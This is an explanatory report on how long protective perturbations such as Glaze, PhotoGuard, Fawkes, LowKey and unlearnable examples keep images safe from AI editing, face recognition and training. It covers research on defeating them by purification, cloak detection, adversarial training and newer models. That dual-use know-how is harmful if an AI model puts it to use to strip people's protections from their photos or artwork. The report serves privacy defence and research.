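# How long protective perturbations keep images safe from AI misuse

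## How protective perturbations work and what it means for one to last

A protective perturbation, or cloak, is a small change that an image's owner makes to its pixels before publishing it, in order to disrupt AI models that later process the image. People notice little or no difference, but a model that edits the cloaked image or learns from it should produce distorted or useless output.

In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too faint for people to see could make a neural network misclassify almost any image. For about a decade, researchers studied these "adversarial examples" mainly as a security threat. Artists, photographers and people who post pictures of themselves now use the same effect in protective perturbations to defend their images. Here, "defender" means the person protecting the image and "attacker" means the person misusing it, even though the defender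 is technically the one attacking a model.

Protection is hard to maintain over time because the defender settles on a perturbation when the image is published, while an attacker can keep a copy, try several ways of removing the perturbation and wait for better models.

### From the owner's computer to the editor

The owner of a 12-megapixel portrait might run a protection tool on their computer. The tool adds the perturbation and rounds every colour value to one of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can store. Once the owner posts the file, they no longer control how it is used. A face-recognition service may index the portrait, a scraper (a program that collects images in bulk) may copy it into a training collection, or a stranger may use an AI image editor to turn it into a scene that never happened.

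Image generators can sometimes get people's photos without a scraper. When Meta launched its image generator Muse Image in July 2026, anyone could tag a public Instagram account in a request and the system would draw on that account's photos, according to Republic World's *Meta’s New 'Muse Image' AI Can Clone Your Insta Look Without Consent*. Account owners could switch this off, but doing so did not delete images that others had already made.

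The model inside an editor almost never receives the file that the owner posted. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* that current editors first shrink a photo to between 0.25 and 4 megapixels. For the 12-megapixel portrait, that means dividing the width and height by between 1.7 and 7.1, and the owner does not know the exact factor. The protection therefore has to work after processing that the owner can neither see nor control.

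Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey of the field from August 2026, put this chain into a short formula. The owner turns the original x into a protected version T(x) that differs from x by no more than a small amount ε. The protection works if

F(g(T(x))) ≠ y

where g is whatever processing happens after release, F is the attacker's model or pipeline, and y is the output the attacker wants. The defender chooses T once. The attacker chooses g and F afterwards, with the image in hand and as many attempts as they like.

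### Computing the change

In its simplest form, finding the perturbation δ is an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ)) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here f is a model and L measures its error, meaning how far its output is from what a misuser would want. The perturbation limit, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Most tools solve this problem by projected gradient ascent. The tool calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value slightly would increase the error, and moves the value one small step in that direction. It then brings any value that differs from the original by more than ε back within the limit, and repeats the procedure, typically a hundred times or more.

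A colour pixel consists of three numbers (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. Models usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so papers write epsilon as a fraction. A limit of 8/255 lets each number move by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Published tests use limits from 2/255 to 16/255, and results at one limit are a poor guide to results at another. Changes at the larger limits are sometimes visible. Glaze, a tool for artists, leaves marks that show most on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, as its makers acknowledge.

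The direction of a perturbation matters more than its size. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the editing protection PhotoGuard, compared its perturbations with random noise of the same strength. The random noise barely changed the editor's output, while the perturbations optimised against the model spoiled the edits.

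### Encoder attacks and denoiser attacks

The optimisation's target depends on how the image model works. Most protections target latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion. These models have three parts: an encoder, a denoiser and a decoder. The encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, called the latent. During training, the developers add random noise to latents in many small steps, and the denoiser learns to predict the noise so that the model can subtract it. The decoder turns the denoised latent back into pixels. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and denoises it step by step, guided by a text prompt. To edit a photo, it feeds the photo's latent into this process, so the result depends on how the encoder represented the photo.

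An encoder attack corrupts that first step. Salman and colleagues searched for the δ that minimises ‖E(x + δ) − z′‖², where E is the encoder and z′ is the latent of some useless target, such as a plain grey image. The portrait still looks like a portrait to a person, but the editor works from its latent, which now resembles that of a grey image.

The same paper also describes an attack on the entire editing process. It minimises ‖f(x + δ) − x′‖², where f is the complete editor and x′ is the useless picture it should produce. In one example, the edit placed two men at a wedding. After the encoder attack, the output had visible flaws, but the men still wore wedding suits because the prompt still influenced the result. After the attack on the whole process, the suits were gone. This second attack is computationally demanding because the optimisation has to trace the effect of each pixel back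 through every denoising step. Doing so exceeded the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so Salman and colleagues traced only a few of the steps.

Other protections, starting with AdvDM in 2023, try to maximise the denoiser's error in predicting noise, but they mostly work by disrupting the encoder's output. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, found that a tightly limited change in the pixels could become a change about ten times larger in the latent. The spoiled edits also looked much like what the decoder produced from the disturbed latent without the denoiser. When they perturbed the latent directly, with nearly ten times the usual limit, the denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. Minimising the denoiser's error also protected images, by blurring the edits.

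Later work supports this. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, found that attacks were much weaker when they could not exploit the encoder. Differences built up inside the denoiser but shrank again before the output. *SPIN* (2026) likewise warns that later denoising steps can dampen a disturbance in the model's internals. *CAT* (2025) found that all nine protections it tested distorted the latent, and that an attacker who retrained part of the model could move the latents back towards their undistorted positions.

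Much of this protection therefore depends on one component, the encoder. Developers reuse encoders, so the same perturbation can work against several models. Three editors in the FLUX.2 family share an encoder, and Guo and colleagues disrupted all three with the same protected photos. But a model without an encoder doesn't have this weak point. *Pixel is a Barrier* (2024) found that diffusion models that work directly on pixels largely resisted the kind of perturbations that broke latent ones. A 2025 protection, *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, targets pixel-based models, though according to Zhang and colleagues its evidence covers related models and routine processing, not deliberate removal.

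### Training, fine-tuning and editing

In theory, editing is the simplest misuse to defend against, because the model f already exists and its parameters stay fixed. The defender has to spoil f's output for one particular image.

Protection against training is a different problem because the attacker uses the image, along with perhaps millions of others, to set the parameters of a model that does not exist yet. The perturbation must alter training so that the finished model performs badly on clean images. In the formula, f now depends on δ and on everything else in the collection. Some of these methods minimise the training error so that there is nothing left for the model to learn from the image.

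Fine-tuning falls between the two. The attacker takes a finished model and trains it a little further on a small set of pictures, of one person or by one artist. In the best-known case, style mimicry, the attacker fine-tunes an image model on an artist's works so that it produces new images in that artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) designed the perturbations in *Glaze*, which they call cloaks, to prevent this. Because the set is small, each cloaked image affects the model more than it would in a large training collection, but so does each uncloaked image that the artist posted in earlier years. A perturbation that blocks editing may do nothing against fine-tuning, and vice versa, so any claim that an image is protected needs to specify the misuse.

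### Surrogates, transfer and purification

The defender rarely knows which model the attacker will use, so they compute the perturbation on a substitute, called the surrogate model. Protection then depends on how well the perturbation transfers, meaning how much it disrupts models other than the one it was computed on. Perturbations are more likely to transfer between models that share parts, as the FLUX.2 editors do, than between unrelated models.

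An adversarial example that fails to transfer to an image classifier is just labelled correctly, but a protective perturbation that fails to transfer to a generative model can be removed by that model. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, observe that a model the perturbation does not disturb will redraw the picture based on what it has learned about natural images, and that the redrawn picture largely lacks the perturbation. The attacker can then use this copy in any editor, including the one the defender used as the surrogate.

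This is one form of purification, which means processing a protected image so that the perturbation loses its effect while the picture stays usable. Simpler forms include compression and blurring. Purification takes some work for every image. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026) note in *Beyond User-Side Defenses* that an attacker who instead adapts the model, as in *CAT*, does the work once and can then process any number of images. This requires an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change.

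An adaptive attacker knows which protection the defender used and picks a method to defeat it, but many attackers don't have this knowledge. The attack in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026) requires no knowledge of how the protection works and still weakens it with general-purpose tools. Such a result is more damaging to a protection than a specialist's success because nearly anyone could repeat it. However, a perturbation that survives compression by someone unaware of it may fail immediately against someone who is looking for it.

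### Reading the tests

Four measures recur in the experiments:

- PSNR compares two images pixel by pixel, in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match.
- LPIPS compares two images through the internal features of a trained neural network, and a lower value means that they look more alike.
- FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and a lower value means that the sets are more similar.
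- Human preference records which images people judge better, either directly or through a stand-in such as ImageReward, a model trained on such judgements.

The defender wants the protected photo to closely match the original, but wants an edit of the protected photo to differ greatly from the same edit of the original. PSNR, which is higher when two images are more alike, can measure both. Guo and colleagues report a PSNR between the original and protected photos of about 43 decibels for their method at epsilon 2/255, 38 at 4/255 and 33 at 8/255, so the perturbation becomes steadily more visible as epsilon, the limit on pixel changes, rises. In the PhotoGuard experiments of Salman and colleagues, the PSNR between edits of the protected and original photos was 19.2 decibels with random noise, 14.9 after the encoder attack and 13.6 after the attack on the whole process.

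A large difference between two edits does not prove safety. An edit can differ greatly from the clean one and still be a convincing forgery, and the men in wedding suits show that a visibly flawed edit can still carry out the instruction. ImageReward is also limited because it does not check whether the person in the edit still looks like the person in the photo.

Zhang and colleagues propose three questions for any protection. The first is whether its designers tested it on the same model they optimised against, one with shared components, or one they had no access to. The second is whether they tried no countermeasures, routine operations such as resizing, or removal by someone who knows about the protection. The third is how realistic the test was, which can range from a laboratory experiment to an outside check, such as a commercial service or human judges, to sustained real-world use.

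By their ratings, 18 of the 34 protections they list against editing and other uses of finished models have faced an informed countermeasure, 9 have faced only routine operations and 7 have faced neither. The higher rating means that a protection was tested, not necessarily that it held up. Among 15 protections against fine-tuning and imitation, they rate 11 as non-adaptive and credit only two with resistance to purification. Realism is the weakest point, since only three of the 34 have outside evidence beyond studies with human judges and none has evidence from sustained use.

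### Protection lifetime

Protection lifetime is the time from publication until a given attacker can use the image as if it were unprotected. It depends on the attacker. A stranger who tries one free app and gives up after a bad result may never get past the perturbation, while a company that archives the portrait and tries again with every new model may need anywhere from an afternoon to a year. The two differ in attacker budget, which is the computing, money, working time, skill and waiting time that an attacker will put into the attempt. The same file therefore has many lifetimes, and some of them are zero because some editors already in use on the day of publication are unaffected by the perturbation. Time-limited protection is protection that the image's owner expects to hold only for some period or only up to some level of effort.

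Laboratory results fit this definition only when they are reported with the resources the attacker used. Kang and colleagues argue that a claim of resistance must specify the attack and the computing budget, and they apply this standard to their own work. They trained a model to keep its response to protected images under one kind of tampering. Removing that response then took more than twenty passes through the attacker's training images instead of one, a gain they describe as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

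A perturbation can stop protecting an image when a new model appears. An ordinary software update may replace the encoder the protection depended on, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything clever or even know that the image carries a perturbation. Micah Goldblum, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American that changes in future models could make cloaks obsolete. But a new editor may reuse an old encoder, in which case the protection can carry over.

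Protection can also end when a new removal method appears, even if the attacker's editor stays the same. Glaze's developers tell users that the tool is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm may overcome it. The owner can cloak the portrait again with an improved version of the tool and replace the file, but the attacker's saved copy still has the old perturbation.

Last, the attacker may find an unprotected copy, such as an earlier upload, a version that a friend posted, or the photographer's own file. Better perturbations cannot prevent this, and the usual experiments cannot detect it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker has only the protected image. That assumption is reasonable for a new portrait that its owner has shared nowhere else, but it is already false for someone with ten years of public photos, at least when the attacker wants the person's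 likeness and can use any picture of them.

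## Fawkes and LowKey against an attacker who waits

Face recognition suits a patient attacker because a company can collect public photos with names attached and keep them for years. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a free tool meant to stop such companies, in 2020. A group mostly from the University of Maryland released another, LowKey, in 2021. By May 2022, people had downloaded Fawkes more than 840,000 times, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026).

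### How the two cloaks work

A recognition system finds the face in a photo, rotates and scales it to a standard position and crops it. A neural network called the feature extractor then converts the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. A good extractor places photos of the same person close together and photos of different people far apart. The company keeps the embeddings of named photos in a gallery. To identify someone in a new photo, the system looks for the gallery embedding nearest to that photo's embedding.

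Someone who uses Fawkes or LowKey can alter only the photos they post, which may end up in the gallery. They can't alter the new photo that the system tries to identify, which might come from a security camera or a stalker's phone. The cloak therefore shifts the embeddings of the posted photos so that the system stores false features under the user's name, a tactic researchers call data poisoning. An uncloaked photo taken later lands near the person's true position, where the gallery has no picture of them, so the system returns someone else.

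*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) reported more than 95% protection however the company trained its model, more than 80% when the company also had some uncloaked pictures, and 100% against commercial services. In *LowKey* (2021), Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues doubted that these figures would carry over to large systems. Fawkes assumed that a company trains its model on each person's pictures, whereas large systems use a ready-made feature extractor and only compare embeddings. Such a system stores the false features from cloaked pictures but does not train on them. The Fawkes test against commercial services had also used a gallery of only 50 images.

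LowKey targets this kind of system directly. Leaving out scaling factors, it solves

maximise Σᵢ ( ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ) − α · LPIPS(x, x′)

where x is the original photo, x′ is the cloaked one and each fᵢ is one of four feature extractors that serve as surrogates. A finds and aligns the face as a real system would, and G blurs the picture. The two distances push the cloaked photo's embedding away from the original's, both with and without blurring. The last term penalises visible changes, and α sets how heavily.

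Cherepanova and colleagues cloaked the gallery pictures of 100 people and tested two commercial services. Amazon Rekognition named the right person in 93.7% of new photos when the gallery pictures were uncloaked, 77.5% when they were cloaked with Fawkes, and 0.6% with LowKey. Police often want a list of suspects, so the team also measured how often the right person appeared among the 50 closest matches. By that measure, Rekognition found 94.9% of Fawkes users and 2.4% of LowKey users. For Microsoft's Azure service, the team reported only how often the closest match was right, which was 74.2% of the time with Fawkes and 0.1% with LowKey.

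### A game played in rounds

All these tests used recognition systems that existed when the user cloaked the photos. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) studied what happens afterwards in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Like others in the data-poisoning literature, they call the person who cloaks the photos the "attacker" and the company that trains the model the "defender". This report does the reverse, calling the person the defender and the company the attacker.

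The first game is static, with a single exchange. The defender takes photos X with identity labels Y and releases cloaked versions, X′. The attacker trains a model f on X′ and Y. The defender wins if the cloaked photos still look like the originals and f misidentifies a new, uncloaked photo x with true label y, so that f(x) ≠ y.

The dynamic game repeats this exchange in rounds. In each round the defender posts new pictures, perhaps with a newer cloak, and the attacker adds them to an archive and may train on all of it. Suppose that in round 5 the attacker finds a training method that withstands the cloaks of rounds 1 to 4. The attacker can then train on only the pictures from those four rounds, so a better cloak in round 6 doesn't help the defender.

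This works because faces change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model trained on pictures of someone aged 20 reliably recognised the same person at 30. A cloak therefore has to defeat every model that appears over many years, because the attacker needs only one that works. Unlike in a typical arms race, the defender can't respond to a new model by changing the cloaks on photos the attacker already has.

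The attacker also knows more than the user. Fawkes and LowKey have to be public for ordinary people to use them, so a company can run either tool on as many pictures as it likes. The company's model is secret, and the user never finds out whether the cloak worked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool might add secret randomness for each user, so that learning to resist one person's cloak would not help with another's. They call designing such a tool an open problem and note that it would do nothing against an attacker who waits for better models.

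The order of moves reverses when someone changes their appearance in front of the camera, for example with a printed pattern. The company has already chosen its model by then, so the person can adapt to it. The second-mover argument therefore applies to pictures the attacker has stored, not to every use of adversarial examples against face recognition.

### Training on the tools' own output

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran their experiments on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity served as the user. The team cloaked 70% of that person's pictures, the "online" ones, at the tool's strongest setting and left everyone else's unchanged. The system then matched each of the user's remaining, uncloaked pictures to a person by finding the nearest embedding. The team ran each test 20 times, with a different celebrity each time, and averaged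 the error rate, the share of these uncloaked pictures that the system matched to someone else.

The cloaks worked against WebFace, a standard feature extractor. The error rate was between 55% and 77%, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

The team then simulated an attacker who knows about the tools. They ran pictures of 265 celebrities through Fawkes and LowKey and fine-tuned the extractor on the cloaked and original versions together, training it to give both similar embeddings. When they tested it on other celebrities, the cloaks no longer protected anyone. Error rates fell to between 5% and 8%, according to *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the paper in ICLR Blogposts. The same extractor also resisted the cloaks on a second collection, of 150 celebrities. The team had an advantage because they started with a version that the Fawkes developers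 had already trained to resist perturbations. But that version came with the public tool, so a real attacker could have used it too.

Ben Zhao, one of the Fawkes developers, had argued against this approach in the University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition*. He said that training on cloaked pictures would corrupt the company's model, because the model couldn't distinguish a person's cloaked photos from the uncloaked ones. That is a reasonable objection to training on scraped photos, but it doesn't apply to a company that makes its own cloaked copies of pictures it already has, since the company knows which ones are cloaked.

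An attacker can also learn to tell which scraped pictures are cloaked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on pictures of 20 others. For both LowKey and Fawkes at its strongest setting, it found 99.8% of the cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. A detector trained only on Fawkes also recognised LowKey pictures, with 99.4% accuracy. One trained only on LowKey found just 44% of Fawkes pictures but raised no false alarms. A company could use such a detector to discard a person's cloaked pictures and keep the uncloaked ones, and the police could use it to single out people who try to avoid recognition. LightShed, a later tool that removes artists' cloaks, also relies on access to public protection software.

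A company might not bother with a resistant model if only a few people use cloaks and the model is slightly worse for everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues addressed this by using two models. The system runs its most accurate model first and uses the resistant one only if it finds no close match. Since Fawkes and LowKey tend to push embeddings away from all faces, a missing match is a sign of cloaking. On ordinary pictures, the system was at least as accurate as the most accurate model alone, and it needed the second model for fewer than 2% of them.

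At least one company may have trained against Fawkes. BGR reports that in early 2021 the Fawkes developers found evidence of this in Azure and updated their tool in response. The University of Chicago described the exchange as a "cat-and-mouse arms race". Such training might explain some of Azure's success against Fawkes in the LowKey tests, but not Amazon's.

### What waiting alone achieved

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues go further and argue that the attacker need not know about cloaks. An "oblivious" attacker switches to a better feature extractor when one comes out and runs the stored pictures through it. They say both tools failed against techniques that appeared less than a year after the cloaks. The release dates make it hard to treat that interval as a measured lifetime.

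| Date | Release | Result in the tests of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Fawkes 0.3 | Worked only against WebFace, the model it was computed on |
| January 2021 | LowKey | Worked against all the standard face extractors, including MagFace |
| January 2021 | CLIP, OpenAI's general model for images and text | Resisted both tools after the team adapted it to faces |
| March 2021 | MagFace, a face extractor | Resisted Fawkes but not LowKey |
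| April 2021 | Fawkes 1.0 | Worked against older extractors but not MagFace or CLIP |

Fawkes 0.3 failed against FaceNet, VGG-Face and ArcFace, all of which were available before its release, so its lifetime against those models was zero. It also failed against *MagFace* (2021), which introduced a way to train one model both to recognise faces and to judge the quality of a face picture. *MagFace* appeared eight months after Fawkes 0.3, but those eight months are not the lifetime of Fawkes because the earlier models already defeated it.

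Fawkes 1.0 was an improvement. It caused a 100% error rate in Celeb1M, its new surrogate, and the cloak also transferred to the older extractors. But it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month before Fawkes 1.0, so an attacker already using MagFace didn't have to wait for a newer model.

LowKey comes closest to a protection that worked and then expired. No standard face extractor beat it, but a face-recognition model that the team built from CLIP did. Unmodified CLIP recognised 83% of ordinary FaceScrub pictures and made errors on 29% of the LowKey user's pictures. Fine-tuning on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. The team then blended the parameters of the original and fine-tuned versions, a technique other researchers had described in 2021. The blend recognised 92% of ordinary pictures, and its error rate against LowKey was 16%,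 about twice the rate for unprotected people.

So within about a year, someone with enough skill could undo most of LowKey's protection. This does not show that waiting alone is enough. The researchers knew about LowKey, chose CLIP partly because it was known to tolerate altered images, and had to adapt it themselves. They knew of no face-recognition system built on CLIP. A company that had made the more obvious upgrade, to MagFace, would still have failed to recognise LowKey users.

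Radiya-Dixit and colleagues measured decay more directly in a separate experiment on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos of objects and animals. They took four image classifiers available to a user in 2015 and computed perturbations against all of them, with a limit of 16/255. The perturbations reduced how often the classifiers' top five guesses included the right label from 93% to zero. The team then tested 14 newer models on the same perturbed pictures.

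ResNet-101, from December 2015, ranked the correct label first for only 8% of the perturbed pictures, compared with 76% of the clean ones. An attacker can choose the best model available, so the best result of each year matters most. The best result on perturbed pictures rose from 15% in 2016 to 25% in 2017 and 49% in 2018. In October 2020, a vision transformer, a newer type of network, reached 57%, compared with 83% on clean pictures.

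Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the perturbations as nearly ineffective against later models. That is fair for top-five accuracy, since the vision transformer scored 86% on perturbed pictures and 97% on clean ones. But perturbations computed against 2015 models still lowered a 2020 model's first-guess accuracy by 26 percentage points. The perturbations' effect also declined unevenly. Two versions of the same network from May 2019, trained in different ways, scored 26% and 44%, and a model from April 2020 did worse than the best one from 2018. Training seems to matter as well as age, so the results don't give a rate at which other perturbations will weaken. The classifiers also had to label the perturbed pictures themselves, whereas a face cloak has to disrupt recognition of other, uncloaked pictures.

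Zhang and colleagues stress that newer models are still vulnerable to adversarial examples despite a decade of changes in network design, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that a new cloak computed against CLIP could fool CLIP. But a new cloak does not protect pictures already in the archive.

### Old pictures and uncloaked ones

In a simulation by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, users who switched from Fawkes 0.3 to version 1.0 had little protection. The researchers cloaked half of a user's pictures with each version and tested them on Celeb1M. The error rate was 6% with the mixed set, compared with 100% for Fawkes 1.0 alone.

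Protection collapsed because the system identifies people by the nearest embedding. Fawkes 0.3 didn't disrupt Celeb1M, so the embeddings of the older pictures stayed close to the person's true position, and a new photo of the person matched one of them. The newly cloaked pictures had embeddings far away, but the system needed only one close match. To restore protection, the user would have to remove the old pictures from the attacker's archive.

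An uncloaked picture can also defeat the protection, whichever model the attacker uses. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that one uncloaked picture among cloaked ones was enough to break both tools. Shan and colleagues had reported more than 80% protection for Fawkes when some uncloaked pictures leaked. The results probably differ because a model trained on all of a person's pictures can learn the false features from the cloaked majority, whereas a nearest-match search needs only one uncloaked picture. Zhao said in the University of Chicago article that a person's cloaked pictures would eventually outnumber the older ones, but that would help less against a nearest-match search, which could still find an older one.

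Attackers can exploit this without a detector by building the gallery only from pictures posted before the first face cloaks came out and matching new photos against those. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that even a perfect cloak would have come too late for most people. Later pictures often go uncloaked too. In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report that few people regularly use these tools on the photos they share, partly because visible changes to the face conflict with how they want to look.

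Radiya-Dixit and colleagues see legislation as the only real remedy. They also warn that cloaks can do harm, since people who trust the tool may post photos they would otherwise have kept private. The commentary in ICLR Blogposts accepts their experiments but objects that laws come slowly and differ between countries, and that a technical stopgap would help in the meantime. LowKey might have been such a stopgap in early 2021 for someone with no usable pictures online, but it would have done very little for someone with a public photo from 2015.

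### Tests from 2026

The 2021 experiments were easier on the cloaks than real use would be, because the team cropped and aligned all faces beforehand and the perturbations did not have to survive a company's own processing. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined the effect of that processing in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*. They reviewed how 13 face protections published between 2021 and 2026 had been tested and found that the developers of many had shrunk the whole photo to the recognition model's input size, although a real system detects, aligns and crops the face first.

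Parlayıcı and colleagues tested the same protected photos with both procedures. A standard attack, which spreads its changes evenly over the picture, prevented a match for 54.8% of photos with the shortcut and 24.4% with realistic processing. On three modern recognition models not used to compute the perturbation, this attack lost 90% to 98% of its apparent protection. A second attack, which concentrates its changes on the face, lost 20% to 69% on those models.

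Resampling was the main cause of the loss, and cropping contributed little. A realistic system enlarges the face relative to the shortcut, so it samples the pixels at different positions. Moving those positions by half a pixel of the shrunken image lowered the standard attack's success by up to 55.5 percentage points. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included the alignment step in the optimisation, the standard attack's success under realistic processing rose from 24.4% to 74.6%. The gains extended to the modern models and a commercial service.

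LowKey included this step in 2021, and its developers also tested it against a gallery of other photos of the same person. Later methods dropped both practices. Parlayıcı and colleagues showed that a freshly computed perturbation can still disrupt current recognition models, and that some published protections may never have worked as well as reported. They did not test Fawkes or LowKey pictures, so their results don't show how long either cloak lasted.

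Lagogiannis and colleagues tested the two older tools, Fawkes and LowKey, on open-source versions of ArcFace, VGGFace2 and FaceNet. They compared each cloaked picture with its own uncloaked original, the hardest case for a cloak, and counted how often the system still matched the two as the same person. With LowKey, the match rate was 97% on both ArcFace and VGGFace2 and 47% on FaceNet. With Fawkes at its strongest setting, it was 86% on ArcFace, almost 100% on VGGFace2 and 52% on FaceNet.

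These numbers are not good evidence of ageing, because the three extractors date from between 2015 and 2018, and LowKey had worked against the same families of models in the tests of Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. The tests also had different criteria for success. A cloak succeeds in a gallery search if someone else's picture is nearer, whereas in a comparison of two pictures it has to push the embedding past a fixed distance. Image size may also have affected the results, since Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had shrunk their pictures to the size at which LowKey worked best. When Lagogiannis and colleagues compared different photos of the same person, LowKey did about as well as their own strongest filters, and Fawkes did worse. Protection fell when both photos carried the same cloak, so a cloaked reference picture can help an attacker recognise other cloaked pictures.

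Their own filters visibly change a photo. The ones they trained against both ArcFace and VGGFace2 did much better than the older tools in the harder test. With the best of these, a black-and-white filter, ArcFace matched 1% of pictures, VGGFace2 matched 8%, and FaceNet, which the team had not used in training, matched 10%. Filters trained against ArcFace alone beat the older tools only on ArcFace. VGGFace2 still matched almost every picture altered with these filters, and FaceNet matched between 87% and 97%, more than it did with LowKey.

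People could still download Fawkes in early 2026, BGR reports, although its effect on current commercial systems was unclear. Its code last changed in August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. A photo cloaked with that code today carries a perturbation designed for recognition models that are already more than three years old.

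## Unlearnable examples and the limits of certificates

Fawkes and LowKey are designed to hide one person from a search. Unlearnable examples are meant to make pictures useless for training more broadly, so that a classifier trained on them does badly on unprotected pictures. The attacker has more work to do than in a gallery search, but can also choose how to train the model.

### False cues and wrong features

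Suppose an attacker collects labelled photos to train a classifier that tells cats from dogs. For each photo, the training program compares the classifier's answer with the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. If the classifier gives a cat photo a 60% probability of showing a cat, the usual measure of error is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The correction to the classifier's output is proportional to the 40-percentage-point gap between that probability and 100%.

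Error-minimising noise, which Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Unlearnable Examples*, reduces how much a classifier adjusts in response to each protected photo. The defender adds a faint pattern to a cat photo that raises the classifier's probability of "cat" to, say, 99%. The error drops to 0.01 and the missing probability to 1%, so the photo changes the classifier about one-fortieth as much as it would without the pattern. Dog photos get a different pattern. The classifier can then label nearly every training photo correctly from the patterns alone, and it learns little about ears or snouts. New photos have no pattern, so the classifier is close to guessing when it labels them.

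To find the noise, the defender solves

minimise over θ and δ the average of L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where f_θ is a surrogate model with parameters θ, and y is the correct label. In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained the surrogate for ten steps, updated the noise on all the pictures, and repeated this until the surrogate mislabelled fewer than 1% of them. The defender can compute separate noise for each picture or one pattern for a whole class, such as all cats.

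Adversarial poisons raise the error instead. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), the defender trains a surrogate on clean photos, freezes it, and perturbs each cat photo until the surrogate classifies it as a dog, while keeping the label "cat". A new classifier trained on these photos learns to associate doglike features with the label "cat", so it classifies real dogs as cats and can do worse than guessing.

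Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabelling the perturbed pictures with the surrogate's wrong predictions. A classifier trained on the relabelled pictures did almost as well on clean pictures as one trained on clean data. The perturbations therefore contained usable features of the wrong class. An attacker can't easily do this, because finding the wrong labels requires the defender's surrogate.

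### The original results

Both teams used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, error-minimising noise computed for each picture reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard classifier, from 94.8% to 19.9%. Using one noise pattern per class instead reduced it to 16.4%. Adversarial poisons reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 6.3% at the same limit, and to 40.1% at half that limit.

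Huang and colleagues had reported that error-raising noise did not stop models from learning when it was computed separately for each picture. Fowl and colleagues got a different result, possibly because they optimised their noise for 250 steps instead of 20 and simulated random changes to the pictures as they did so.

The defender had perturbed every training picture in these tests. When Huang and colleagues left 20% of the pictures clean, accuracy rose to 86.9%. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.3%, so the protected pictures added only 2.6 percentage points. The perturbations therefore work for an owner who only wants to avoid contributing to the model, but they do not stop others from building it with clean pictures.

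Unlearnable examples work better for someone who can protect all pictures of themselves, because a face classifier treats each person as a separate class. Huang and colleagues protected the photos of 50 out of 10,575 people, and the classifier recognised 16% of new photos of those 50, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the 16% to 8%. But when Huang and colleagues used the same network to judge whether two photos showed the same person, it still did well on the protected people, because it had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525. Large face-recognition systems work by such comparisons, so unlearnable examples offer little protection against these systems unless nearly everyone protects their photos.

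### Training methods that restore accuracy

Adversarial training was the most effective countermeasure to error-minimising noise in these early tests. At each step, the attacker perturbs the training pictures to make the current model fail, then trains the model to label them correctly. If the cat-and-dog classifier starts relying on the faint cat pattern, the attacker's perturbation can cover it with the dog pattern, so the model has to use features that survive such changes, like the shape of the ears. This takes more computation, but the attacker doesn't have to know how the defender made the noise.

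In experiments by Huang and colleagues, adversarial training raised the accuracy of models trained on images with error-minimising noise from 19.9% to about 85%. Tripling the noise to 24/255, while the attacker still trained against changes of 8/255, lowered accuracy only to 79%.

Random changes to the training pictures helped less. Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, reached 58.5% on noise computed for each picture but 17.6% on class patterns. Fast AutoAugment, which alters contrast, brightness and sharpness, among other things, reached 42.7% on the first and 22.9% on the second.

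*Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared three protections that each use one pattern per class: error-minimising noise, the paper's own variant of that noise, called provably unlearnable examples (PUE), and One-Pixel Shortcut, which changes a single pixel chosen separately for each class. The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures after different kinds of training.

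| Training method | Error-minimising noise | PUE | One-Pixel Shortcut | Unprotected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% | 10.6% | 13.0% | 94.9% |
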